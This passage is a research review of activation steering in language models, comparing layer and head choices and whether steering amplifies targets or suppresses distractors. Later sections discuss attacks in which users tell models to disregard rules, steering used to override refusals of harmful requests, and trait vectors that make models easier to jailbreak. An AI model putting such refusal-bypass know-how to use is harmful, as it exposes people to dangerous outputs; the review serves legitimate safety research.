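In most comparisons, steering works best in the middle layers or a little later, not in the shallow layers, as we would expect if it had to act before the model worked out meaning. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) found the best results about 35% to 52% of the way through two Llama models and Mistral, and 63% to 70% of the way through Qwen2.5. The best layer can also depend on the target. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) warns that testing at one fixed layer can make steering look unreliable when it would have worked well at another.

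The best layer for steering a concept may not be the best layer for detecting it. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, probes worked best at layer 27 and steering worked best at layer 20. One possible reason is that few layers remain after layer 27 to process the steering edit.

Steering too early can also fail, because later layers can undo it. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering a single layer towards happiness changed the activations there, but the change disappeared within a few layers and did not affect the output, whereas steering a range of layers did. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* gives a similar explanation for why Llama-3.3-70B recovered from irrelevant steering more clearly at layer 33 than at layer 50. However, the researchers chose layer 33 because it gave clearer results.

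Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, tested every layer of two models separately. They trained a single vector at each layer by rewarding correct answers to maths problems, so each layer had a vector suited to it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B has 28 layers, numbered from 0. These are some of its average scores on six maths tests:

| Layer steered | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 14.3 |
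| 0 | 35.1 |
| 16 | 40.1 |
| 22 | 35.5 |
| 23 | 20.9 |
| 24 | 21.1 |
| 25 | 38.2 |
| 27 (last) | 29.4 |
| All | 42.9 |

Steering worked well at most layers, including the first, but not at layers 23 and 24. The drop was smaller when the model always chose its most likely token, with scores of 31.4 and 33.4 at those layers and 40.8 at layer 25. To find the cause, the researchers trained vectors at several points between layers 24 and 25. Performance recovered once they inserted the vector just after the normalisation step at the start of layer 25, so that step was limiting its effect. A steering method can therefore look ineffective because of one step in one layer, even if the target is good and the model can respond to it elsewhere.

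The vectors also worked differently at different depths. The last-layer vector mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of the prompt gave about three quarters of the vector's improvement. This is a very clear case of amplification. It also shows that "early" can refer to the layer or to the position in the answer, because this edit was in the last layer but mattered mostly for the first word. The vector one layer earlier also promoted "To", but it worked largely through the final feedforward step and hardly depended on attention.

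A vector added early doesn't seem to become the vector that works in a later layer as it travels through the model. The change caused by the layer-14 vector had a cosine of 0.53 with layer 15's own vector, but only 0.11 with layer 20's. Yet by the end of the model, vectors from every layer except the last had pushed the activations in similar directions, with cosines of at least 0.75. Sinii and colleagues conclude that the layers learned different mechanisms. If so, a single vector might amplify the target at one depth and suppress a competitor at another, and a result from one layer may not show which description fits steering in general.

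### Choosing attention heads by what they cause

The choice of component within a layer can matter too. In *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads that control whether a model refuses, flatters the user or writes in verse. They used pairs of prompts that differ by a word, such as "Respond in prose" and "Respond in verse". They replaced each head's output on the prose prompt with its output on the verse prompt, and measured how much this favoured the verse response over the prose one. They then steered the heads with the largest effects.

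They repeated the experiment on three models of 10 to 14 billion parameters, using three steering methods, ten strengths and twelve fractions of heads, from 1% to all of them. A response counted as a success only if it clearly showed the target and was fluent and relevant. Steering heads chosen by swapping outputs succeeded 40% of the time on average, compared with 34% for heads chosen by probes and 27% for random heads. With good settings, steering at most 5% of heads succeeded at least 80% of the time in all but one case.

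The researchers also chose heads by turning each one off and measuring the effect on the two responses. Heads chosen this way gave a success rate of only 26%, no better than heads chosen at random. Turning a head off tests whether the model needs it, while swapping in its output from the other prompt tests whether it can introduce the target. The heads that a behaviour depends on are apparently not always the best ones for amplifying it, much as the features that represent what a model reads are often poor for changing what it writes.

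However, these averages include many settings that nobody would use, and steering every head sometimes worked just as well. In Qwen-14B, adding the difference of means to all the heads made the model refuse 94% of the time at a strength of 1, but success fell to 6% at a strength of 2. With the best 5% of heads, success was at least 80% at every strength from 5 to 9. So the main benefit of choosing heads carefully may be that it makes a working strength easier to find, rather than that it improves the best result. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues expect the choice to matter more for subtler targets or for several at once.

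### Does a model still process what it ignores?

In one sense, a transformer has late selection built in, because it runs every token of the prompt through all of its layers, whether or not the model later attends to that token when it answers. In Broadbent's theory, by contrast, limited capacity keeps ignored input from being fully processed. It remains an open question whether content the model is supposed to ignore still influences the answer.

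In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) studied what happens when a prompt forbids a concept. The name comes from a 1987 study by Daniel Wegner and colleagues, which found that telling people not to think of a white bear can make them think of it more. Ramnauth and Scassellati used 17 concepts and 136 prompts, such as a request to describe an arctic environment. Each prompt had versions that told the model to include the concept, to avoid it, or to avoid something unrelated, and one that left the concept out. They ran most of the tests on Llama-3.1-8B.

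Probes could still detect the forbidden concept throughout the model. On tokens associated with the concept, their average score in the last layer was 0.85 when the prompt forbade it, 0.87 when the prompt asked for it and 0.26 when the prompt left it out. This is not very surprising, since these bans named the concept, but it also remained detectable when the ban only described it, for instance as a large white mammal that lives in the Arctic. The average score over all layers was then 0.55, compared with 0.77 when the prompt asked for the concept and 0.14 when the prompt left it out.

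The results for attention are more mixed. Some heads attended more to the concept under a ban on it than under a request for it. The largest increase, in head 4 of layer 14, was 0.068 of the head's total attention. But averaged over all heads, attention to the concept was slightly lower under the ban (about 0.010 versus 0.012). This average also did not differ reliably from the average under an unrelated ban (p = 0.55), though with only seven pairs of prompts, the comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

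The result for individual heads may also have a simpler explanation. In the examples given, the ban ends with the concept's name ("Do not mention white bear"), while the request has more words after it ("Include white bear in the description"). A head that favours recent tokens would attend more to the name in the ban, whatever the ban means. Head 4 of layer 14 also attended more to the concept under its own ban than under an unrelated one (p = 0.006), but the model has 1,024 heads, so we would expect about six of them to show a result that strong by chance.

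Ramnauth and Scassellati also found that answers scored higher on similarity to a concept when the prompt forbade it (0.285) than when the prompt left it out (0.273). The difference is small, and answers under an unrelated ban scored higher still, at 0.297, so having any ban in the prompt might explain the increase. They report that no answers broke the ban, but they excluded answers that named the concept, and 33 of the 408 answers are missing from that condition.

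These results fit late selection better than early selection, because the model clearly represents the forbidden concept but usually doesn't write it. They don't support the stronger claim that forbidding a concept makes the model represent it more than asking for it does. We also don't know whether the model needs this representation to avoid the concept. Ablating the concept's direction only at the tokens of the ban could test this. If the model then mentioned the concept more often, it must have needed the representation to obey, and an edit meant to suppress the concept could have the opposite effect.

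## Which account predicts where steering is reliable and generalises?

If steering amplifies a target, it should be most reliable when the examples used to compute the vector consistently show the same target, because a badly estimated vector would strengthen the wrong thing even on a simple prompt. If steering suppresses distractors, reliability should depend more on whether each input contains a distractor that the vector suppresses.

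The agreement among the examples is a single number for each vector, so it might explain why one behaviour is easier to steer than another, but not why the same vector works on one question and backfires on the next. Competing content might explain that variation because it can differ with every question. Researchers have mostly measured properties of the examples, so the amplification account's prediction has been tested much better.

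### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to look closely at how steering varies between inputs. They used 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about personality and attitudes, with Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. Each question has one answer that shows the target behaviour and one that doesn't. They measured the gap between the two answers' logits at seven steering coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line, whose slope they call the steerability. If the slope is 2, raising the coefficient by 1 moves the gap by 2 in favour of the behaviour. If it is negative, steering has the opposite of its intended effect.

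Steerability varied widely between questions for every behaviour, and for several behaviours it was negative on almost half the questions. The answer format was part of the reason. The researchers had balanced the training examples so that "Yes" and "No", or "A" and "B", stood for the behaviour equally often, but many vectors still worked better when one particular answer stood for it. This bias explained much of the variation in some sets of questions and little in others.

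For example, a vector with such a bias might move the gap by 1 through the behaviour itself and also raise "Yes" relative to "No" by 2. The gap would then move by 3 where "Yes" shows the behaviour and by −1 where "No" does. The average effect of 1 looks like success, but the gap moves the wrong way on half the questions. The amplification account predicts this kind of failure, where the fault is in the vector rather than the questions. However, balancing the examples should have prevented a bias this simple, and Tan and colleagues don't know what causes the bias.

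They also tested the vectors on prompts with an added instruction to show more or less of the behaviour. Steerability on the original prompts predicted steerability on the changed ones fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen (1 would mean identical rankings). But steerability was lower on average on the changed prompts, and for some behaviours the vectors transferred badly. Transfer was somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly on both kinds of prompt, although the correlations between difference in behaviour and transfer success were weak (−0.26 and −0.46). The suppression account can explain this, since a prompt that changes the model's behaviour has probably added or removed a competitor. But the prompt might equally have changed how the model represents the target, or how much further steering could increase it.

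Behaviours that were easy to steer in one model were usually easy in the other (rank correlation 0.77), so Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. Amplification could explain this result, but so could suppression, because each dataset supplied both the examples for the vector and the questions for the test. Some behaviours may be hard to steer because their examples give a poor vector, and others because their questions contain strong competitors. Building two vectors for one behaviour from different datasets, and testing each on both sets of questions, would help to distinguish these causes.

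### What the training examples predict

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of unreliable steering in the examples used to build the vectors. Braun extended the analysis in a master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. Both studies used 36 of these sets of questions on Llama-2-7B-Chat, with 250 pairs of examples to build each vector and 500 other questions for testing. Steering moved the model the wrong way on about a third of the questions, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across individual behaviours.

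Two measures of the training activations predicted both the average effect and the share of questions that moved the wrong way:

- **Agreement.** This is the average cosine between the steering vector and the differences that it averages, one for each pair of examples.
- **Separation.** This is the d′ between activations with and without the behaviour, measured along the steering vector.

The amplification account predicts the first result. The second result fits both accounts, because a low d′ can mean either that the examples barely express the target or that they contain a lot of other content that varies along the same line. In the latter case, similar content would probably interfere when the vector is in use.

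Braun also trained classifiers on the same activations, and these fully separated the two groups even for behaviours that were hard to steer. But each classifier had 1,000 activations of 4,096 numbers each, and with so many dimensions, some direction will separate almost any two groups of that size. The separation therefore doesn't show that the model represents every behaviour clearly and that the vector just points in the wrong direction.

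### Different vectors with similar effects

Braun and colleagues built steering vectors from seven kinds of training prompt. The prompts ended with the answer, began with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, began with five worked examples, or combined these. The cosine similarity between vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, but no kind of prompt clearly gave better steering. Behaviours that were easy to steer with one kind of prompt were usually easy with the others.

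Two nearly perpendicular vectors can both amplify the same target. Vectors with a cosine of 0.07 are 86° apart, so a target direction halfway between them would have a cosine of 0.73 with each. The vectors would differ in whatever else they had picked up from their prompts. They might instead work in different ways, for instance by suppressing different competitors. If they do share a target, averaging them should cancel some of what they don't share and give a better vector, which would be easy to test.

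In the thesis, adding instructions to the training prompts made the differences within pairs much more consistent. In some cases, a vector built from ten pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector built from all 500, for most behaviours. Yet these vectors were not the best at steering, as they should have been if consistency were enough to make steering reliable. The differences may have mainly reflected the instruction, which was the same in every pair, rather than the behaviour. Consistency therefore seems to help only when the differences reflect the target behaviour. The test questions had no instructions, so the comparison may also have favoured vectors from prompts without them.

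The different vectors succeeded on the same behaviours but often on different questions, and for some pairs of vectors the correlation across questions was negative. If steering fails on a question because the question contains strong competing content, every vector for that behaviour should tend to fail on it. The mismatch is some of the best evidence against the simplest form of the suppression account. A defender could reply that each vector suppresses different competitors. The answer format might also be responsible, if one vector favours "Yes" and another favours "No".

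### Agreement also makes the vector longer

Part of the link between agreement and steerability may be arithmetic. When the differences point in different directions, they partly cancel, so their mean, the steering vector, is shorter. If all the differences have the same length, the steering vector's length is that length times the agreement.

Suppose one behaviour has the differences (4, 3) and (4, −3), and another has (1.4, 4.8) and (1.4, −4.8). All four have length 5, but their means, the steering vectors, are (4, 0) and (1.4, 0). A coefficient of 1 therefore moves an activation almost three times as far for the first behaviour. The second will look harder to steer even if the model responds equally to each unit of movement.

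In Braun's data, steering vectors for the least steerable behaviours were at most about half as long as those for the most steerable. The individual differences had similar lengths across behaviours, but on average they were about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable. The tests did not correct for vector length, which could explain some of the correlation with the average effect. It is a worse explanation for questions that move the wrong way, because a weak push in the right direction should still help a little.

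Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, repeated the analysis on a larger scale, with six models from 3 to 14 billion parameters and 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖v‖² / (spread with the behaviour + spread without it)

Here ‖v‖ is the length of the steering vector, and each spread is the total variance of one group's activations over all dimensions. They computed the ratio for each dataset at each layer and compared it with steerability. They also measured intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many dimensions the differences between paired examples occupy.

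| Predictor | Correlation in each model | Controlling for dataset | Controlling for layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Agreement | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

Across all the models, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, so it accounts for about 58% of the variation in steerability between combinations of dataset and layer. Controlling for dataset compares layers on the same questions with identical competing text, and the ratio still predicts which layers respond best. However, the rank correlation with this control is only 0.56, so a few layers with very high ratios may account for part of the 0.74 correlation.

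The vector's length is a problem here too, because it appears in the ratio and also determines how far each coefficient moves the activation. On the personality datasets, squared length alone had rank correlations of 0.44 to 0.74 with steerability, while the spread had correlations of −0.30 to −0.59. The full ratio did better than length alone in five of the six models, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.79 overall. Length therefore doesn't explain the whole correlation, but we can't tell how much would remain if all the vectors had the same length. The spread is the study's closest measure of competing content, and a larger spread goes with weaker steering. But it is calculated from the training examples, so it doesn't measure the competing content in the particular question that someone is trying to steer.

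Bhattarai and Alhanai also investigated why the ratio predicts steerability, using artificial activations with a known target direction. Each activation was a sum of the target and 20 to 120 other active features. The ratio correlated strongly with how close the steering vector was to the true direction (rank correlation 0.91) and only weakly with the number of other features (−0.33). They conclude that the ratio predicts steerability because it indicates whether the vector matches the target direction.

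This explanation is plausible, and the amplification account depends on it. But the experiment doesn't rule out a role for distractors, because it involved no steering and the other features were in the examples, not in a prompt. The weak correlation with the number of other features may also reflect the settings. The ratio grows with the square of the gap between the two groups, which varied 81-fold, and falls with the number of other features, which varied only sixfold.

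### Can a better vector rescue an unsteerable concept?

Braun concludes that unreliability mainly comes from how the model represents a behaviour, and that better training data probably can't fix it. Some behaviours may indeed need more than one direction, as general refusal seemed to. But *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) shows that hundreds of concepts that looked unsteerable could be steered with a better vector.

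They used a benchmark of 512 concepts, including fears, moods and fields of expertise. To build a vector, they took 400 general statements, such as "Life is what you make it", and wrote prompts asking for an opinion on each. Half the prompts had a prefix, such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage". They recorded activations near the end of each prompt and trained a predictor on them to detect the prefix. The direction that the predictor relied on most became the steering vector.

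The end of each prompt consists of four tokens that introduce the model's reply, and earlier work had always recorded activations at the same one. Davarmanesh and colleagues instead chose a token separately in each layer, picking the one that paid most attention to the prefix. These are the percentages of concepts that they could steer in Llama-3.1-8B:

| Concepts | Token used in earlier work | Best of the four tokens | Token chosen by attention |
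|---|---|---|---|
| Moods | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Personas | 62.5 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| Experts | 54.7 | 54.7 | 78.6 |
| Love of a place | 20.0 | 76.7 | 77.9 |
| Fears | 10.3 | 74.5 | 72.7 |
| Average | 49.3 | 73.5 | 78.2 |

Most of this gain comes from matching the token to the type of concept. For fears and places, the first of the four tokens worked far better than the usual one. Experts were the only type that improved much beyond what the best single token achieved.

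They next trained the predictor on how much the token attended to the prefix, not just on whether there was a prefix. This brought the success rate to about 95%, nearly double that of the earlier method. They also developed a way to choose which layers to steer, but steering all of them worked best in this model.

The second change helps because a prefix works better on some prompts than on others. A prefix telling the model to act afraid of snakes matters a lot for a question about its greatest fear, but hardly at all for one about the colour of the sky. Suppose a prefix always changes the activation by 2 in some irrelevant direction, and by 4 in the target direction when it works. If it works on a quarter of the prompts, the average change is 1 in the target direction and 2 in the irrelevant one, so the vector has a cosine of only 0.45 with the target. Using only prompts on which the prefix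 works would raise the cosine to 0.89.

A cleaner estimate of the target probably explains most of the gain. The model and the concepts stayed the same and only the method of building the vector changed, so the earlier failures can't all be due to strong competitors in the test prompts. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the vector and saw the effect. But they did not measure how close the vectors were to the true target. A vector built at a different token might also be better at suppressing the model's usual way of answering, which would raise the score.

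The results don't directly contradict Braun's either. Davarmanesh and colleagues mostly steered towards roles and moods in free text at many layers, while Braun changed the choice between two answers at a single layer. Davarmanesh's score counts concepts, so it doesn't show how often steering failed on individual prompts.

### Edits that depend on the input

If competing content varies between inputs, an edit that adapts to the input should be more reliable than a fixed vector. Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, use a method that works like this:

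1. Divide the activations without the target behaviour into clusters of similar activations, and do the same for those with it.
2. Match the two sets of clusters so that activations have to move as little as possible overall.
3. Compute a vector from each starting cluster to each target cluster matched with it.
4. For a new input, add a weighted average of these vectors, giving more weight to those whose starting cluster is close to the input's activation.

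The edited activation is h + α Σ wᵢⱼ(h)(bⱼ − aᵢ), where α is the strength, aᵢ is the centre of a starting cluster, bⱼ is the centre of a target cluster, and the weights w depend on the input and add up to one.

The main test was to override refusals in seven models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. With ordinary additive steering, the models complied with between 74% and 95% of 104 harmful requests. With the cluster method, they complied with between 80% and 98%. Each model gained 1 to 7 percentage points, and scores on general tests changed little. In the ablation version, the gains were at most about 5 points. The improvement was consistent but small, so a single vector already produced most of the effect for this behaviour.

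The gain is also consistent with both accounts. Suppose two kinds of request have average activations of (0, 2) and (0, −2), and the target is at (3, 0). The ordinary steering vector is (3, 0), which moves the first kind to (3, 2). If the cluster method gives all the weight to the nearest cluster, it adds (3, −2) and moves the first kind to (3, 0). It adds the same amount of the target and also removes the 2 that marked the kind of request. If that 2 was competing with the target, the method is suppressing a distractor specific to the input. But clusters could also help because the model represents the target differently in different contexts, in which case the method would be amplifying the target more accurately. To tell these apart, one could keep the ordinary vector and add only the part of the cluster edit that removes something from the input.

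Other methods vary the strength of the edit, which makes sense if the best strength differs between contexts. In ablation and in Vu and Nguyen's gated rotation, the size of the edit depends on the activation. If the edited concept is a distractor, these methods apply the suppression account. If it is the target, and the edit increases it, they amplify the target while leaving irrelevant contexts alone. Better reliability from varying the strength is therefore not evidence for either account unless we know what the strength depends on.

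Braun's results also suggest that strength is not the main problem. The differences between paired examples varied in length by about the same relative amount for easy and hard behaviours, but they varied more in direction for the hard ones. Still, the distance between two training examples isn't necessarily the strength a new prompt needs.

### The missing experiment

The amplification account better predicts which behaviours people can steer, and the results from choosing a better token suggest that the link is at least partly causal. No study has shown that either account predicts which inputs steering will fail on. The obvious way to test the suppression account is to keep the vector fixed while varying the number of distractors in the prompt, but none of these studies did this.

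A researcher could do this by building one vector, fixing its strength and adding different numbers of competing passages to the same questions. Adding neutral passages of the same length instead would show whether longer prompts alone weaken steering. The researcher would also need to run the unsteered model with each number of passages, and to measure log-odds instead of probabilities, which hardly move when they are already near 0 or 1.

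Here is what each account might predict, with made-up numbers. The target contributes 2 to the log-odds of the wanted answer, and the distractors subtract 1, 3 or 6. Amplification adds 2 to the target, and suppression halves the distractors:

| Distractors | Log-odds without steering | With amplification | With suppression | Gain from amplification | Gain from suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
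| Few (1) | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Some (3) | −1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Many (6) | −4 | −2 | −1 | 2 | 3 |

In a real model, the gain from amplification might shrink as distractors are added, because normalisation would scale down the steering vector along with everything else. A gain that grows with the number of distractors would therefore be good evidence for suppression. The test should include both distractors that appeared in the vector's negative examples and distractors that did not. If the vector works by suppressing particular competitors, the gain should grow only for the first type.

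Repeating the test with vectors of different quality, all rescaled to the same length, would show whether reliability depends more on how well the vector estimates the target or on which distractors are present. If well-estimated vectors succeed on nearly every input and poor ones fail regardless of the distractors, the amplification account predicts reliability better. If even the best vectors fail on inputs with distractors they don't suppress, improving the estimate of the target will not be enough to make steering reliable.

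## Which account predicts failure when the context works against the steering?

The closest existing evidence comes from studies of steering in adversarial contexts, where someone has written the input to defeat the steering. They might tell the model to ignore its rules, show it many examples of the unwanted behaviour, or ask it to play a character who would behave badly.

If steering amplifies a target, it should fail when the opposing context is strong enough to outweigh the fixed push. If it suppresses distractors, it should fail only if the suppressed behaviour can arise along another direction.

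To see how this works, suppose that two directions contribute to an unwanted behaviour and that later layers simply add up the contributions. An ordinary prompt contributes 3 along the first direction. One hostile prompt contributes 10 along the first direction, and another contributes 10 along the second. Each edit acts only on the first direction:

| Edit | Ordinary prompt | Hostile prompt, first direction | Hostile prompt, second direction |
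|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Subtract 3 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Directional ablation | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Subtraction behaves here like the fixed push in the amplification account because its size doesn't depend on the prompt, even though it sounds like suppression. It also has an advantage over ablation, because it still pushes against the behaviour when the prompt uses the second direction.

Bigelow and colleagues found that the model's behaviour changed suddenly at certain combinations of steering strength and number of examples in the prompt. A fixed push might therefore seem to hold up well as examples that work against it are added, and then fail abruptly.

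### A vector trained both to add and to remove

The most relevant test uses the two-way vectors of Wu and colleagues, whose training method is called Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS). Each training example has an instruction, an ordinary answer and an answer that works in the concept. For instance, the concept answer to a question about noble houses in a fantasy series might be full of gambling terms. Training favours the concept answer with the vector added at a random strength, and the ordinary answer with gated removal. The two scores are

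added: Δ₊ = β₊L(concept answer) − L(ordinary answer)

removed: Δ₋ = β₋L(ordinary answer) − L(concept answer)

where L is an answer's average log-probability per token under that edit. Training increases both scores. The weights β₊ and β₋ are at least 1, and grow when the unsteered model finds the favoured answer less likely than the other one. This mostly affects β₊, because few models would mention gambling unprompted.

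The objective is asymmetric because it uses a different operation in each direction. An earlier method, BiPO, instead reversed the sign of the same vector, and it also required the steered model to stay close to the original. Wu and colleagues dropped that requirement because the original model would hardly ever give the answers that steering aims for. On the two smaller models, BiPO's vectors scored about 0.2 out of 2 for adding concepts, compared with 0.6 to 0.9 for RePS.

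The table shows scores for RePS vectors and for written instructions on four Gemma models. For the two smaller models, it shows the score from the better of two layers.

| Model | Adding, instruction | Adding, vector | Suppressing, instruction | Suppressing, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.70 | 0.76 | 1.40 | 1.21 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.08 | 0.89 | 1.45 | 1.10 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.49 | 1.23 | 1.30 | 1.04 |
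| Gemma-3-27B | 1.55 | 1.27 | 1.26 | 1.03 |

Written instructions did better than steering in every case except adding concepts to the smallest model. Wu and colleagues suppress concepts after training by ordinary subtraction, so the suppression scores, both here and under attack, measure the effect of a fixed push.

### Suppression under attack

For the attacks, Wu and colleagues used 20 behaviours that mostly follow simple rules, such as answering with emojis or only in Spanish. They tried to prevent each behaviour either by subtracting a vector or by writing a rule against it, before or after the user's message. In one test, the user told the model to disregard the rule. They also tested vectors trained only to add the behaviour. These are the suppression scores for the two larger models:

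| Defence | 12B, no attack | 12B, attack | 27B, no attack | 27B, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule before the message | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Rule after the message | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| Vector trained only to add | 1.04 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| RePS vector | 1.10 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.73 |

The RePS vectors lost 21% and 24% of their scores under attack, while the rule placed before the message lost 44% and 64%. Part of the vectors' lead existed before the attack, because they were already better at preventing these particular behaviours. The researchers also chose the vectors' strengths using the runs without an attack, which probably inflated the scores from those runs a little.

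In the smallest model, however, the rule before the message lost only 8% of its score, while the RePS vector lost 22% at one layer and 43% at the other. Wu and colleagues suggest that larger models are easier to attack this way because they are better at following instructions, including an instruction to ignore the rule. If so, the vectors' advantage in large models may come mostly from the weakness of written rules.

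The attack weakened the fixed push, as the amplification account predicts, but didn't defeat it. The simplest explanation for the difference from written rules is that a user can tell a model to disregard a sentence but not a vector. That difference between text and activations has little to do with whether the edit amplifies or suppresses. The vectors trained only to add a behaviour also held up well when subtracted, so training with removal isn't necessary for this kind of robustness. Testing gated removal under the same attacks would be more informative, because the suppression account predicts that gated removal should stay almost as effective when a prompt merely evokes the behaviour more strongly.

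Wu and colleagues also gave Gemma-3-12B up to 200 examples of answers that broke the rule. The vector then worked much better than a rule placed before the examples, but only about as well as a rule placed after the question. Because the prompts were so long, Wu and colleagues steered only the last 100 tokens of the prompt and the answer. The vector and the later rule therefore both acted near the end of the context, so position may have mattered as much as the choice between a vector and a rule. Position also mattered in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, where vectors at four prompt tokens resisted hostile prompts less well than vectors at every token.

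*Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) makes a similar argument about adding a style. A company might steer its model to write its reasoning in dense jargon, so that competitors find it harder to train their own models on the output. A user can override a written instruction to use jargon by asking for plain English, but can't directly access an added vector. The request still influences the rest of the activation, though, and can oppose the jargon there without changing the vector.

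### When steering helps the attacker

Steering can also unintentionally make an attack more effective. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tried to stop four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters from refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Four of their five methods add a vector. The fifth finds one direction for mistaken refusals and another for justified ones, then ablates only the part of the first that is perpendicular to the second.

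They then tested the models on harmful requests, with and without text meant to bypass refusals. The table shows each method's effect on the results in percentage points, averaged over the four models. Safety is based on another model's ratings of how harmful the answers were.

| Method | Harmless requests answered, first test | Harmless requests answered, second test | Safety, no attack | Safety, attack |
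|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | +17 | +25 | −3 | −19 |
| Direction from a probe | +15 | +28 | −4 | −16 |
| Vector trained on good answers | +10 | −1 | +2 | −12 |
| Vector trained as both probe and edit | +15 | +21 | −2 | −17 |
| Ablation | +13 | +35 | +2 | −14 |

Steering hardly changed safety without an attack, but under attack safety fell by 12 to 19 points from an average of 67% in the unsteered models. Ablation lost slightly less safety than the three additive methods that worked on both tests, and it gained the most on the second test, but the differences are small. So removing a direction also made the models less safe under attack, even though the researchers had chosen the direction so that removing it would leave justified refusals intact.

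Part of the explanation may be that an attack brings a request closer to the point where the model complies. Suppose that steering always raises the log-odds of complying by 2. If they start at −5, the probability of complying rises from 0.7% to 4.7%. If an attack has already raised them to −1, the same steering raises the probability from 27% to 73%. Steering can therefore look safe on ordinary requests but greatly increase compliance under attack. Goyal and Daumé's plot of the activations in one model fits this explanation, since harmful requests with an attack lay close to harmless ones.

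They found a similar problem when they steered models to trust information in the prompt over what the models had learned in training. The steered models also became more likely to use irrelevant or misleading text. We would expect this if steering amplifies everything in the prompt, distractors as well as the target.

### Suppressing refusal by accident

Even vectors for traits that seem unrelated to safety can change how a model responds to harmful requests. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They added vectors for traits such as openness, sycophancy and claims of self-awareness, and counted how many of 100 harmful requests succeeded, either alone or combined with one of two simple attacks.

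Depending on the trait, steering raised the success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. Without an attack, the change was usually below 15 points. But in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the self-awareness vector raised the success rate from 4% to 42% alone and to 80% with an attack.

The cosine between a steering vector and the model's refusal direction predicted the effect of steering on vulnerability to attack much better than the meaning of the trait did. Steering towards openness or sycophancy generally made models easier to attack, as one might guess, but steering towards coordination with other AIs made them harder to attack. Under one of the attacks, the cosine had a correlation of −0.92 to −0.95 with the effect of steering in five of the models, and no clear relationship in the smallest. In the largest model, a cosine of −0.1 went with an extra rise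 of about 19 points for each unit of steering strength. The reported statistics imply that each correlation comes from only about nine vectors.

Li and colleagues then removed the refusal direction from each vector before adding it, which should have fixed most of the problem if the overlap caused it. The average change in the success rate shrank by only about 15% to 25% in the five larger models, and by 11% in the smallest. For example, under one attack the average change in the 14-billion-parameter model fell from 20.6 points to 17.4.

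The overlap accounts for at least 85% of the variation between vectors but only about a fifth of their effect, which is odd. The overlap may mostly be a sign of something else in the vectors that also affects refusal. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on several directions, or that later layers restore the part they removed. The first suggestion is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that one direction is enough to control safety refusals, because more than one choice of direction worked. Some of the remaining change could be noise, since each of the 100 requests counts for one percentage point.

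Neither account predicts these results well. The amplification account suggests that adding openness should do mild damage across many tasks, but here the damage was large and mostly affected one behaviour. On the suppression account, steering weakens whatever competes with the target, but refusal doesn't seem to compete with openness on ordinary prompts. A vector can apparently amplify its target and also suppress a behaviour nobody meant to change. This can show up in ordinary use too. In the Qwen models, the self-awareness vector reduced mistaken refusals of harmless requests, and a vector aligned with refusal greatly increased them.

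### Can a model notice and resist steering?

A model might resist unwanted steering better if it could detect the steering. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven models to report whether a vector had been added to their activations and which concept it represented. On concepts outside the training data, the best model detected 95.5% of the vectors and named the right concept 71.2% of the time. None of the models reported a vector when there wasn't one. Before training, the models detected at most about 8% of vectors.

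However, detection did not help the models resist steering. In a test on factual questions, the researchers added vectors for plausible wrong answers. All five models gave the wrong answer more often after detection training, by 4 to 25 percentage points. In Gemma 2 9B, the rate rose from 14% to 40%.

Part of the reason is that strong steering often made the original models write nonsense, which doesn't count as giving the wrong answer, while the trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer clearly. The training also damaged the models more generally. Gemma's accuracy on arithmetic problems fell from 83% to 13%, and one of the Qwen models complied with 23% of harmful requests even without steering, up from 1%. So the results don't show that awareness itself makes steering more effective. Testing that would require comparing these models with models that had received a similar amount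 of unrelated training.

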